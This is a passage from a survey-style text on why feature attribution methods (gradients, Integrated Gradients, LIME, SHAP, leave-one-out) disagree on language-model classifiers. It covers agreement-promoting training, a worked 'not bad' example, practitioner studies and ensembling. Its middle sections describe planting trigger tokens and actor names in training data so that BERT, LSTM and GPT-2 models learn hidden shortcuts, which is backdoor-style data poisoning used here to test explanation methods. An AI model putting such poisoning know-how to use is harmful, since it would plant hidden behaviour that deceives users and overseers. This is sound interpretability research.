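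The conicity penalty didn't raise agreement for DistilBERT on SST and TREC, but it may have been too weak to do so. The three-point limit allowed a weight of only 0.1 on those two datasets, compared with 5 on SUBJ and 1 on IMDb, where agreement did rise. The SST and TREC results may therefore not count against entanglement as the cause. It's also possible that tying helps for another reason, such as making the model simpler.

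Without LIME in the comparison, these results don't show whether tying brings gradient and perturbation methods closer together.

### Low agreement on easy examples

Jukić and colleagues found that methods tended to agree less on texts the model found easy. They counted an example as easy if the model classified it correctly after each of the five passes through the training data, ambiguous if it did so after two or three of them, and hard if it never did. The next table gives the average Pearson correlation between methods on DistilBERT, without a penalty and with tying.

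| Dataset | Easy, no penalty | Easy, tying | Ambiguous, no penalty | Ambiguous, tying | Hard, no penalty | Hard, tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | .28 | .52 | .48 | .74 | .40 | .57 |
| SST | .24 | .57 | .36 | .63 | .30 | .55 |
| TREC | .33 | .49 | .50 | .62 | .32 | .40 |
| IMDb | .34 | .48 | .42 | .59 | .36 | .51 |

Without a penalty, agreement is lowest on easy examples in every dataset except TREC, where it is 0.01 lower on hard examples. It is highest on ambiguous examples in every dataset. Choosing correctly classified texts with obvious keywords, as Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues did, may therefore lower agreement instead of raising it.

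Jukić and colleagues offer two connected explanations. An easy text often contains several words that would each be enough for the right label, so the prediction can be justified in many ways. Small changes to the embeddings then also hardly affect the model's representation of the text. They found that the more confident the model was, the smaller the gradient of this representation tended to be (a correlation of −0.39). This relationship largely disappeared after training with tying.

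The first explanation fits the invented review with "superb" and "wonderful", where leave-one-out and Shapley values disagreed because the two words were interchangeable. The second explanation is less convincing here because Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were designed to handle flat regions.

### Training for agreement directly

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, made agreement itself part of the training objective. In effect, their method minimises

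$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s(a, b) + (1-\mu)\, p(a, b)\big],$$

where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, $a$ and $b$ are two attributions of the same prediction, and $s$ and $p$ are their Spearman and Pearson correlations. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy. For $a$ and $b$ they used the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, because training requires methods that can be differentiated. Ranks can't be, so they replaced them with a smooth approximation.

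The experiments used small neural networks and three tabular datasets with six or seven features, not text. With $\lambda = 0.5$ on housing data, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients put 96% of feature pairs in the same order, up from 87%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%, although the objective included neither. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

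A network trained for agreement could make all the attributions agree on something uninformative. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data. In the electricity data, LIME put at least one of these in its top five for 11.8% of predictions after ordinary training and for 9.1% after training for agreement. With SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, the rate fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. So the attributions still distinguished useful features from useless ones after training for agreement.

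Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested whether greater linearity explained the networks' increased agreement. They measured how well a linear function fitted each network's output on flat slices through the input space. The fit improved as $\lambda$ increased, so training for agreement makes a network more linear. But weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, also improved the fit and left agreement almost unchanged. Greater linearity is therefore not enough to produce agreement, perhaps because the gradient and gradient times input can rank features differently even in a linear model.

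### Whether higher agreement means better explanations

Every method in these experiments increased agreement between attributions by changing the model. The new model's attributions may be easier to trust, but they don't show which attribution of the original model was right, so the approach is only useful to someone willing to deploy the new model.

A simpler model can be an improvement for someone who relies on attribution scores, because a single list of scores describes a model completely when the effects of the words add together. If a penalty reduces the interactions between words, that reduction could both raise agreement between methods and make their attributions more accurate. The models' smoothness would then not be a reason to dismiss the higher agreement.

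The gain probably depends on how much the task needs those interactions. Jukić and colleagues tested only single-text classification, where models that ignore context already do well. They expect agreement to be higher from the start in tasks such as translation, where the model must keep information about each word. Under the conicity penalty, accuracy dropped on CNN and correlation was lower on SNLI, which suggests that the benefits may not carry over to tasks that compare two texts.

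Higher agreement can also arise without a gain in faithfulness. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that treating agreement as a sign of quality assumes that most methods are close to the truth, which they can't verify. In an image study, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify brain tumours in MRI scans, with an extra loss that encouraged its heatmaps to stay consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. This training objective improved one property of the explanations but left their faithfulness unchanged.

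The share of the heatmap that fell inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Three tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. When Akter and colleagues restored the highlighted pixels first, the new model's probability recovered slightly faster than the old one's (0.78 against 0.73, where higher is better). When they deleted those pixels first, the old model did better (0.36 against 0.41, where lower is better). The third test, which removed whole regions, gave 0.57 for both. They used one dataset and one training seed, and the differences are about as large as the variation between subsets of the data.

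The equivalent test for text would be to train DistilBERT with and without tying, remove random groups of words, and check how well the summed attribution scores predict the change in each model's output. Better predictions along with higher agreement would show that the penalty makes the attributions more accurate, whereas higher agreement alone would show only that it makes the methods more alike.

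## Whether disagreement shows that a method is unfaithful

Low agreement between attribution methods can look like proof that most of them are wrong. Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a decision, so when methods disagree, at least one of them must be unfaithful. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A trained model has one true ranking of the tokens for each prediction.
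2. A faithful method recovers that ranking.
3. The methods' rankings differ.
4. Therefore, at most one of these rankings is faithful.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and there is plenty of evidence that the third premise holds for transformer classifiers. Neely and colleagues doubt the first. They suggest that a ranking may capture only a small part of a model's behaviour, in which case several different rankings could be faithful to the same prediction.

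### One computation, several rankings

A trained model performs one fixed computation for each input, but that computation need not contain a single ranking of the words. Similarly, a company has one set of accounts, but its departments may rank differently by revenue than by how much profit the company would lose if each one closed. Neither ranking is wrong, and asking which department is "most important" doesn't settle which one to use.

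Attribution methods can measure different facts about the same computation: how steeply the output changes with a word's embedding, how much the output falls when the word is removed, or the word's average effect over all orders in which the words can be added. In the earlier review with "superb", "wonderful" and "nice", these measures led to opposite rankings.

The first premise is nearly true if the output is a sum of separate contributions, one per token. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They say that heatmaps rely on this assumption, but they do not endorse it.

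When a model's output is a sum of separate contributions from each token, those contributions give a single ranking of the tokens. Leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values then agree if they share a baseline. If their exact scores differ under a shared baseline, the output is not such a sum, and there is much less reason to believe in a single ranking.

### A word that reverses another

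Suppose a classifier's output is positive for praise and negative for criticism, and depends only on whether "not" and "bad" are present:

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "bad" | −1 |
| "not" | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 |

Adding "bad" first changes the output by −1, and adding it after "not" changes it by +0.5, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.25. For "not", the changes are 0 and +1.5, which average 0.75. Leave-one-out instead removes each word from the full text. The output falls from 0.5 to 0 without "bad" and from 0.5 to −1 without "not", so the scores are +0.5 for "bad" and +1.5 for "not".

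The two methods give "bad" opposite signs, although both rank "not" first. A study that compared only the rankings would report perfect agreement. Adding a word can make the rankings differ as well. If "charming" adds 0.3 whatever else is present, it ranks above "bad" by absolute score under Shapley values (0.3 against 0.25) but below it under leave-one-out (0.3 against 0.5).

Both scores for "bad" are correct. Deleting it from "not bad" really would lower the output by 0.5, and its average effect over the two orders really is −0.25. But most people would describe the model's reasoning differently: "bad" is negative, and "not" reverses it. Neither list contains that. With $n$ and $b$ equal to 1 when "not" and "bad" are present, the whole model is

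$$f(n, b) = -b + 1.5\,nb.$$

The reversal is in the product term, which a list with one score per word can't show separately. Shapley values split the term's value of 1.5 equally between the two words. Leave-one-out gives the full 1.5 to each word, so its scores add up to 2.0 when the output is 0.5.

Quite different models can produce the same list of scores. The model $0.75n - 0.25b$ has the same Shapley values and the same output for "not bad", but in it "not" doesn't reverse the effect of "bad". The model $-1.5 + 1.5n + 0.5b$ has the same leave-one-out scores and the same output, but in it "bad" counts as mild praise. Someone who sees only one of the lists can't tell which model produced it.

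Comparing the leave-one-out scores with the Shapley values can reveal the interaction between the two words. Each word's leave-one-out score exceeds its Shapley value by 0.75, which is half of the interaction. In a text with more than two words, the gap for a word combines all the interactions it takes part in, so a gap shows that the word interacts with others, but not which ones.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* notes that importance scores in general show neither a model's logic nor the interactions between words. If revealing a model's reasoning requires showing how words combine, every method that returns one score per word fails on "not bad", even if it agrees with the other methods. An attribution can still be faithful to something narrower, such as the effect of deleting each word.

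### What a faithful method has to recover

The second premise needs a definition of faithfulness. The usual one refers to the model's reasoning process, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers have no standard account of what such a process is or how to compare two of them. Besides the linearity assumption, they find two others behind existing tests:

- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
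- The prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.

Each assumption gives a way to detect an unfaithful method. Under the prediction assumption, for example, a method fails if it gives very different explanations for two nearly identical inputs that have the same output. But both assumptions concern the results of one method on different models or inputs. Neither implies that two methods must agree on the same prediction.

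*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness more precisely, relative to a tolerance and a set of interventions, such as masking one token. The scores must predict the effect of each intervention to within that tolerance, and the training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. As with "superb" and "wonderful", leave-one-out meets the first condition for deleting a single word from "not bad", and Shapley values meet it for deleting both words.

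The argument that disagreement shows unfaithfulness works once it specifies an intervention. The effects of deleting each word, for example, have one order, apart from ties, so two methods that both claim to estimate those effects can't both be right if their rankings differ. The argument also applies to Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both aim to estimate Shapley values, and to repeated runs of KernelSHAP. It doesn't apply to a gradient and a Shapley value, or to attention and leave-one-out, unless someone presents both as answers to the same question.

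A method can also be partly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because an explanation that simplifies a model loses information and so must be wrong for some inputs. They would rather know for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to be useful.

The argument has a graded version as well. Suppose there is a true ranking $T$, and methods $A$ and $B$ have a Kendall's tau of $\tau_{AB}$ with each other. Whenever $A$ and $B$ order two tokens differently, one of them must be wrong, so without ties

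$$\frac{\tau_{AT} + \tau_{BT}}{2} \le \frac{1 + \tau_{AB}}{2}.$$

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP had a tau of 0.04 with each other on SST-2 with DistilBERT. Their average tau with the true Shapley ranking is therefore at most 0.52, and at least one of them puts 24% or more of the token pairs in the wrong order. One method could still be perfect, both could be moderately good, or both could be useless. Low agreement alone doesn't show which of these is the case, or which method is worse.

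### Planted shortcuts

To find out which method is wrong, researchers need predictions for which they already know the important tokens. The more common test is to delete the highest-scored words and see how the output changes, but this can produce texts unlike anything in the model's training data.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, by Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, begins with a film review in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from the length of the gradient, a middling score from Integrated Gradients, and the lowest score from both gradient times input and LIME. A developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain names with a label would not know what to conclude from these scores. The researchers planted shortcuts in the data themselves so that they would know which tokens the attributions should rank highest.

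Their method is to teach a model a shortcut, a simple rule that settles the label without any need to understand the text. They made up new tokens that never occur in ordinary text and inserted them at random positions in copies of real examples. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Token in context: the same tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also present.
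- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The altered copies made each training set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also added single shortcut tokens to ordinary examples, so that the model would have to learn the full rule. They did this with SST-2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and trained an LSTM and BERT on each version.

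They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, every model trained on the mixed data was at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in these texts predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by less than one percentage point on average.

The next table gives the precision of several methods on SST-2. Precision is the share of the highest-scored tokens that were planted, counting the top token for the first shortcut and the top two for the others. The mask baseline is the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM.

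| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | .95 | .50 | .51 | .99 | .99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of coordinates | .28 | .23 | .28 | .41 | .44 | .42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | .76 | .92 | .29 | .58 | .31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | .72 | .83 | .29 | .58 | .31 |
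| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 1.00 | .87 | .71 | .71 | .58 | .71 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked copies | 1.00 | .84 | .85 | .98 | .88 | .77 |

Disagreement sometimes comes from unfaithful methods, as it does in this setting. One token decides the label, and on BERT gradient times input fails to rank it first in 71% of the texts. (A random ranking would fail in about 95%, since the sentences have some 20 tokens.) Saying that the method measures something else is a weak defense, at least to a developer who wants to find the shortcut.

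The best method also depends on the model. The length of the gradient is nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it usually finds only one token of a pair. For the token-in-context shortcut on the toxicity data, a reader would have to go through an average of 26 tokens in its LSTM ranking to find both. Gradient times input does much better on the LSTM with SST-2, but its precision for the same kind of shortcut is only 0.35 on the longer IMDb reviews.

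Small details of implementation matter as much as the choice of method. Taking the mean of the gradient's coordinates instead of its length lowers precision on BERT from 0.99 to 0.41, probably because positive and negative coordinates cancel. For single tokens in the toxicity data, LIME's precision on BERT rises from 0.67 with 100 masked copies to 1.00 with 3,000.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this ranking of methods. Jukić and colleagues note that planted tokens provide the right answer only for themselves, so the test can't validate a full ranking of the tokens in a text. Chaszczewicz (2023) warns in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that results on data with a known answer may not carry over to real data. The planted tokens were also new to the model and decided the label every time, which ordinary words rarely do. Finally, each result comes from a single training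 run.

### Less extreme tests

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, criticise earlier tests for using only extreme shortcuts, and use actors' names in film reviews instead. They inserted one actor's name into positive reviews only, or another's into negative reviews only, in about 0.3% of the training reviews for GPT-2. When they swapped these names into test reviews, the "bad" actor's name reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and the "good" actor's name reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%.

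A name in this test has a large measured effect but doesn't always decide the label. Eshuijs and colleagues traced this effect to early layers that retrieve information about the name and a few attention heads in later layers that use it to shift the output towards one label. To test this account, they copied the activations this circuit had produced for the "bad" actor into reviews with a neutral name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 points when they inserted the bad actor's name itself.

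The circuit accounts for a little more than half of the effect. It comes closer to explaining the model's reasoning than a list of scores does, because it describes what the model does with the name. Eshuijs and colleagues developed a new attribution method from it that traces the intermediate decisions of attention heads back to the input tokens.

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, built a test for large language models. Each prompt contains several worked examples of a rule, followed by a question. All but one of the examples fit two rules. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number of letters, whereas turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" can only mean adding two. The model should need that one example to choose the right rule, so a faithful method should give the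 example a high score.

One study tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and added up the token scores within each example. Removing one example at a time generally worked best. The length of the gradient often beat gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients was the worst gradient method on all six tasks. No method was reliable across tasks and models, and the gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models.

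Removal did not always identify the key example, which is surprising because the question has no definite answer without it. Ye and colleagues found that the models often had a default rule. When the default is the correct rule, the model gets the answer right without the key example, so removing that example changes little.

The figures for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters support this explanation. On two of the tasks, the model without the key example answered 98% of questions correctly when its default rule was right, and at most 2% when the other rule was right. Each rule was right for half the questions, so the model needed the key example for about half of them. Removal ranked that example first for a similar share, 56% of questions on one task and 50% on the other.

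Removal may therefore have correctly identified what the model relied on in many of the cases counted as errors, and the supposedly known answer may have been wrong. A default can't explain every miss, though, because on another task the default was much weaker (69% against 32%) and removal still ranked the key example first for only 51% of questions. The known answer is more reliable for planted shortcuts because Bastings and colleagues checked that nothing else in the text predicted the label.

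*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies a similar test to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's hidden states into many rarely active parts. It measures how well SHAP scores separate edited features from random ones in 100 pairs of texts that differ by one edit. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1, SHAP reached 0.79 when the edit inserted text and only 0.52 when it removed text. These scores are for features rather than tokens, but they show that a method can perform fairly well or close to chance depending on how researchers create the known answer.

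### Whether agreement is evidence of faithfulness

If disagreement doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful, agreement might still count in its favour. How much it counts depends on whether the methods make their mistakes independently. Suppose that each of two methods puts the decisive token first with probability $p$, and otherwise puts one of the other $n - 1$ tokens first at random. If their errors are independent and they choose the same token, it is the decisive one with probability

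$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2/(n-1)}.$$

With 20 tokens and $p = 0.5$, the probability that two independent methods are right when they agree is 0.95, so agreement between even mediocre methods would be very convincing. But if the second method always copied the first, the probability would stay at 0.5 and their agreement would add no evidence.

The tests with planted shortcuts include a clear case of two methods sharing a flaw. On BERT, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision, to two decimal places, for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. They probably chose nearly the same tokens, and on SST-2 with the single-token shortcut they were wrong 71% of the time. A developer who compared these two methods with gradient length and followed the majority would have rejected gradient length, the only one of the three that was almost always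 right.

BERT's first step may explain why Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agree. This step rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so shrinking the vectors towards zero beforehand doesn't change the output. If Integrated Gradients starts from the vectors before rescaling, the gradients along its path differ only by a common factor, and it ranks the tokens in the same order as gradient times input.

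LIME and the length of the gradient are a better pair because they work so differently. On the same texts, LIME ranked the planted token first in 98% of cases and the length of the gradient did so in 99%, so they agreed on the right answer in at least 97%. However, even unrelated methods can miss the same thing, as leave-one-out and Shapley values both do with the reversal in "not bad".

Chaszczewicz points out that judging a new method by its agreement with an old one assumes the old one is nearly ideal. If gradient times input on BERT were the standard, using the length of the gradient as the attribution would look unfaithful. Jukić and colleagues, who use agreement themselves, recommend combining it with other tests because each test has drawbacks.

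Kamp and colleagues considered whether the majority of methods is more likely to be right, just as a scientific finding is more credible when different approaches confirm it. In their tests with random labels, the plain gradient usually differed most from the other methods and was also the most biased towards certain positions. But on BERT, a form of the plain gradient was the best at finding planted shortcuts.

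The two results don't contradict each other, because a method can have a strong bias when there is nothing to find and still detect a strong signal. An unusual attribution is a reason to test a method further, but not enough reason to reject it. The analogy with science also assumes that the confirming methods are independent, but many attribution methods share the same gradient, baseline, or software library.

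### Different attributions from equally accurate models

The disagreements discussed so far are between methods applied to the same model. Other research compares one method's attributions across different models. People sometimes cite the two kinds of disagreement as one problem, but *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) explicitly separates them.

That study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, nearly all of them tabular, and compared their SHAP scores on cases where all five models predicted the same label. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the Spearman correlation between two models' scores was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

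In data on personal income, for example, the tree-based model XGBoost relied most on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied most on education, sex and age. For 199 of 200 people who got the same prediction from both, the top three features differed between the models. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore flag only one of the models.

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement. The main evidence is a controlled experiment in which SHAP attributions from two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression. This evidence is weaker than it looks because XGBoost makes no random choices under its default settings, so the first comparison was probably between two identical models. The study also computed SHAP exactly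 for the tree-based models but estimated it from samples for the logistic regression, so the attribution method was not quite constant across models.

The results for neural networks are more relevant to text, and they fit the conclusion less well. Attributions from two networks of the same type had an average correlation of 0.55, only slightly higher than the 0.51 between a network and a tree-based model. Retraining the same kind of network can apparently change the attributions almost as much as switching to another kind of model.

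None of this suggests that SHAP is unfaithful. Shapley values depend only on how a model's output changes with its inputs, so two models that give the same output for every possible input have the same Shapley values for a given baseline. The models in the study gave the same label for the original cases, but they must have responded differently to altered ones. Each list of scores can be faithful to its own model, and the argument about a single true ranking doesn't apply because the lists describe two different computations.

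These results are also a problem for the model assumption in Jacovi and Goldberg's list. If "the same predictions" means the same labels on a test set, SHAP would be unfaithful under this assumption for reporting a real difference between the models. The assumption is more plausible if the predictions must match on every possible input, but even then the models could work differently, just as two programs can sort any list into the same order by different procedures.

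In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026), the company Guide Labs argues that even faithful explanations of a finished model can be arbitrary. Equally accurate models can work differently inside, so the explanation depends on which model training happened to produce.

Whether this matters depends on what someone wants to know. If a bank's model rejects someone's loan application, that person may want to know what the model responded to. A faithful attribution answers this, even if the choice of model was arbitrary and another training run would have led to a different answer. Someone who wants to know whether marital status really predicts income has more reason to worry, because an attribution from one of many equally good models is poor evidence about the world.

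Guide Labs proposes building the explanation into training, as it did with its language model Steerling-8B. Every training run uses the same list of concepts, method of adding up their contributions and mask-token baseline. These shared definitions ensure only that scores from different runs measure the same thing, so two runs can still give different scores for the same word.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a model's "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone tests it, and here the claim comes from Guide Labs, a company promoting its own model. The Guide Labs paper also defines token scores as leave-one-out with a mask token, so these scores wouldn't show that "not" reverses "bad" either.

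## What practitioners do when attributions disagree

Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists, in interviews and a later online study, what they do when two attribution methods give different rankings for the same prediction. Researchers often cite the results, although neither study focused on text.

### What data scientists count as disagreement

The 25 interviewees worked for American technology and financial companies and already used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The table shows what the interviewees looked at when comparing two explanations.

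| What differs between the explanations | Interviewees who look at it |
|---|---|
| Which features are at the top | 21 |
| Whether a top feature raises or lowers the output | 19 |
| The order of the top features | 18 |
| The order of two features of special interest, such as salary and credit score | 16 |

They typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features. Krishna and colleagues based their six agreement measures on these answers.

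One interviewee described two explanations of a refused loan, one in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and one in which it counted against refusal. The interviewee would trust the model's prediction with the first explanation but not the second. The choice of attribution method can therefore determine whether someone trusts a model.

Nearly all the interviewees (24) thought that raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns Shapley values. But Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores are on the same scale if both methods explain the same output from the same baseline. In that case, the sizes of the scores help show whether a difference in rank matters.

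### How people chose between two explanations

The online study had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. (The 2022 preprint says 24 in one place, but the 2024 journal version has 25.) Twelve of them had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicts a criminal defendant's risk score from seven features. Krishna and colleagues deliberately picked examples on which the methods disagreed. Unless participants thought the two explanations in a pair agreed completely, they had to choose one or answer "it depends".

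Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. Each method came up only about 40 times, so these percentages are rough. The answer was "it depends" in 38% of cases. Some participants wanted more information, such as the feature values, and others would have asked an expert. Those who chose a method gave three main reasons:

- The method has a better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%).
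- The explanation matches intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data (23%).

None of these reasons involves testing an explanation against the model, which the participants couldn't do because they saw only bar charts of the scores. The study therefore shows which methods people prefer when they have little information, and they may act differently at work.

Krishna and colleagues also asked participants about disagreement in their everyday work. Of the 19 who answered, 14 had encountered it. Seven of those 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method or one with good documentation, and five had no clear way to resolve it. Together, these 12 people make up the often-quoted figure of 86%. The other two would measure how well each explanation fits the model.

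The 86% is 12 of 14 people, fewer than half of all 25 participants. Even if the 14 were a random sample of practitioners, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 98%. Only 6 of the 19 worked with text, while 16 worked with tabular data. In the abstract of the journal version, Krishna and colleagues write more cautiously that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics".

### Practitioners who work with text

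More recent interviews cover text specifically. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people from companies and universities who had experience with both language models and explanation methods. Eleven considered their current methods insufficient for their goals.

Dhaini and colleagues report that all their interviewees used SHAP, LIME or both. Eight mentioned SHAP, seven mentioned LIME and six mentioned gradient methods. If these counts are exact, nobody used both SHAP and LIME, so running several methods may be less common in text work than Krishna and colleagues' interviews suggest.

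Some interviewees had trouble comparing explanations from different methods because there were no benchmarks, though no interviewee was asked directly what they do when two methods disagree. Others wanted datasets in which people had marked the important words, to serve as the right answers. Such datasets would help measure plausibility, but not faithfulness.

### Keeping a favourite method

A team that chooses one attribution method in advance and uses it for everything can't pick whichever explanation it likes best afterwards. But this helps only if the method suits the model and the question.

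An attribution method's good reputation on one kind of data may not carry over to another. Krishna and colleagues gave KernelSHAP 2,000 samples for seven features, which have only 128 possible combinations, so sampling error was probably negligible. But Yang and colleagues found large sampling errors on restaurant reviews. In the online study, the most common reason for choosing KernelSHAP was that it suits tabular data, which doesn't justify using it on text.

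A more recent publication date is also weak evidence for choosing one method over another. The length of the plain gradient, one of the oldest scores, beat Integrated Gradients in the planted-shortcut tests on BERT, though often not on the LSTM.

### Choosing the explanation that matches intuition

Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations match human intuition for the task. They suggest combining this with diagnostic tests. In one of their examples, a moderator reviews a post that a model removed as misinformation. Highlighted passages can help the moderator find the problem, and for that purpose it may not matter much whether the model relied on them.

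Intuition is a poor guide to what a model did. A developer who discarded implausible explanations would have missed the flaw that LIME revealed in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier. One participant in Krishna and colleagues' study reacted more usefully to a strange explanation. Only sensitive features such as age and race seemed to matter, and the participant saw this as a possible sign of biased data.

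Neely and colleagues also give a reason to doubt their own advice. They note that people may not know how to rank words by importance, especially in tasks with two texts. For example, if two words together create a contradiction, it is unclear which one is more important. In such cases, intuition can't settle a disagreement between methods.

People can also prefer explanations that mislead them. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, tested this with 36 students. The students predicted whether a detector would label various texts as human or machine-written, then studied explanations of its decisions on other texts, and then predicted again. Each student saw explanations from one method:

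| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | "I understand why" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74% | 64% | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 76% | 78% | 3.06 |
| Anchor, which gives if-then rules | 69% | 70% | 2.57 |

Students rated LIME the most useful method, but their predictions got significantly worse only after they used LIME. The format may be partly responsible, since LIME showed ten words and SHAP showed a score for every word. Most students had never used explanation methods, so experienced developers might do better. Still, the results show that a feeling of understanding is not a reliable way to choose a method.

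Many user studies measure only how people feel about an explanation. *CafGa* (2025) asked experts which of three attributions best informed them of a language model's decision logic. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), ten experts compared LIME and SHAP explanations of a classifier that detects design problems in software. Half preferred LIME, citing its clarity and ease of use. Clarity and ease of use are good reasons to choose a way of presenting scores, but they don't show that the scores are correct.

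Agreement with human annotations can conflict with tests on the model. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) compared explanations on a fact-checking dataset and on SNLI. Token scores often matched the human annotations less well than random scores did. Among explanations that score pairs of words or phrases, those using Shapley values matched the annotations worst. Yet Shapley values did better on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output falls when the highest-scored parts are removed.

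### Choosing by diagnostic tests

A diagnostic test checks an attribution against the model instead of against a person's expectations. Atanasova and colleagues ran a series of such tests on text classifiers in 2020. According to Neely and colleagues, gradient methods tended to do best in these tests, but the results depended heavily on the model and the task.

Later comparisons also differ on which method is best. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned each method's explanations into a predictor and measured how well that predictor reproduced the original model's outputs. SHAP did best and LIME worst, 0.258 apart in $R^2$. But in the tests with planted shortcuts, LIME was among the best methods on BERT.

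Two tests can support different conclusions even on the same texts. Schoenegger and colleagues mixed sentences from human and machine-written documents. If the detector labelled the mixture as machine-written, they counted an attribution as correct when its top word came from a machine-written sentence. SHAP was correct 69% of the time, LIME 55% and random scores 57%. They also masked the ten highest-scored words in texts that the detector had classified correctly. Accuracy fell by 50 percentage points with SHAP, 47 with LIME and 51 when they masked words at random.

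The masking test therefore gives no reason to prefer either method's top ten words over a random selection. This may be because missing words are themselves a clue for this kind of detector. Practitioners should always include random scores in a masking test, since a large drop means little without them.

There is also a more basic reason why tests can disagree. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity, which compares the change that an attribution predicts with the change that actually occurs. For text it can take the form

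$$\text{infidelity}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\left(\sum_{i \in S} a_i - \big(f(x) - f(x_{-S})\big)\right)^2\right],$$

where $S$ is a randomly chosen set of words and $x_{-S}$ is the text without them. Lower is better. Leave-one-out has an infidelity of zero by definition if $S$ always contains a single word, but another method may win if $S$ contains larger groups.

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* describes the same problem for tabular data, where users have so many metrics that they are unsure how to proceed. Krishna and colleagues suggest deciding what the explanation is for, then choosing the method that best serves that purpose. Teams can choose faithfulness tests the same way. A team that wants to know what happens when a user deletes one word should test single deletions, and it should choose that test before it sees which method scores best.

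### Averaging and voting

Practitioners can combine several attributions instead of choosing one. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of text summarization, describes earlier methods that average ranks or select the top features. It also describes an approach that combines LIME and SHAP, giving more weight to the features they share, and another that weights explanations by how well they align across neighbouring cases.

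Averaging is useful when the methods estimate the same quantity and make independent errors. If each of $m$ methods has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two methods have a correlation of $\rho$, the average has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{m}\right).$$

Averaging five methods reduces the error variance to 20% of its original value if their errors are independent, but only to 84% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. LIME and KernelSHAP work in much the same way, so combining them may help little. Voting has the same problem, since methods that share a flaw can outvote a better one.

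If the methods measure different quantities, the average may not measure anything useful. In the earlier "not bad" example, averaging the leave-one-out score for "bad" (0.5) and its Shapley value (−0.25) gives 0.125, which matches neither effect.

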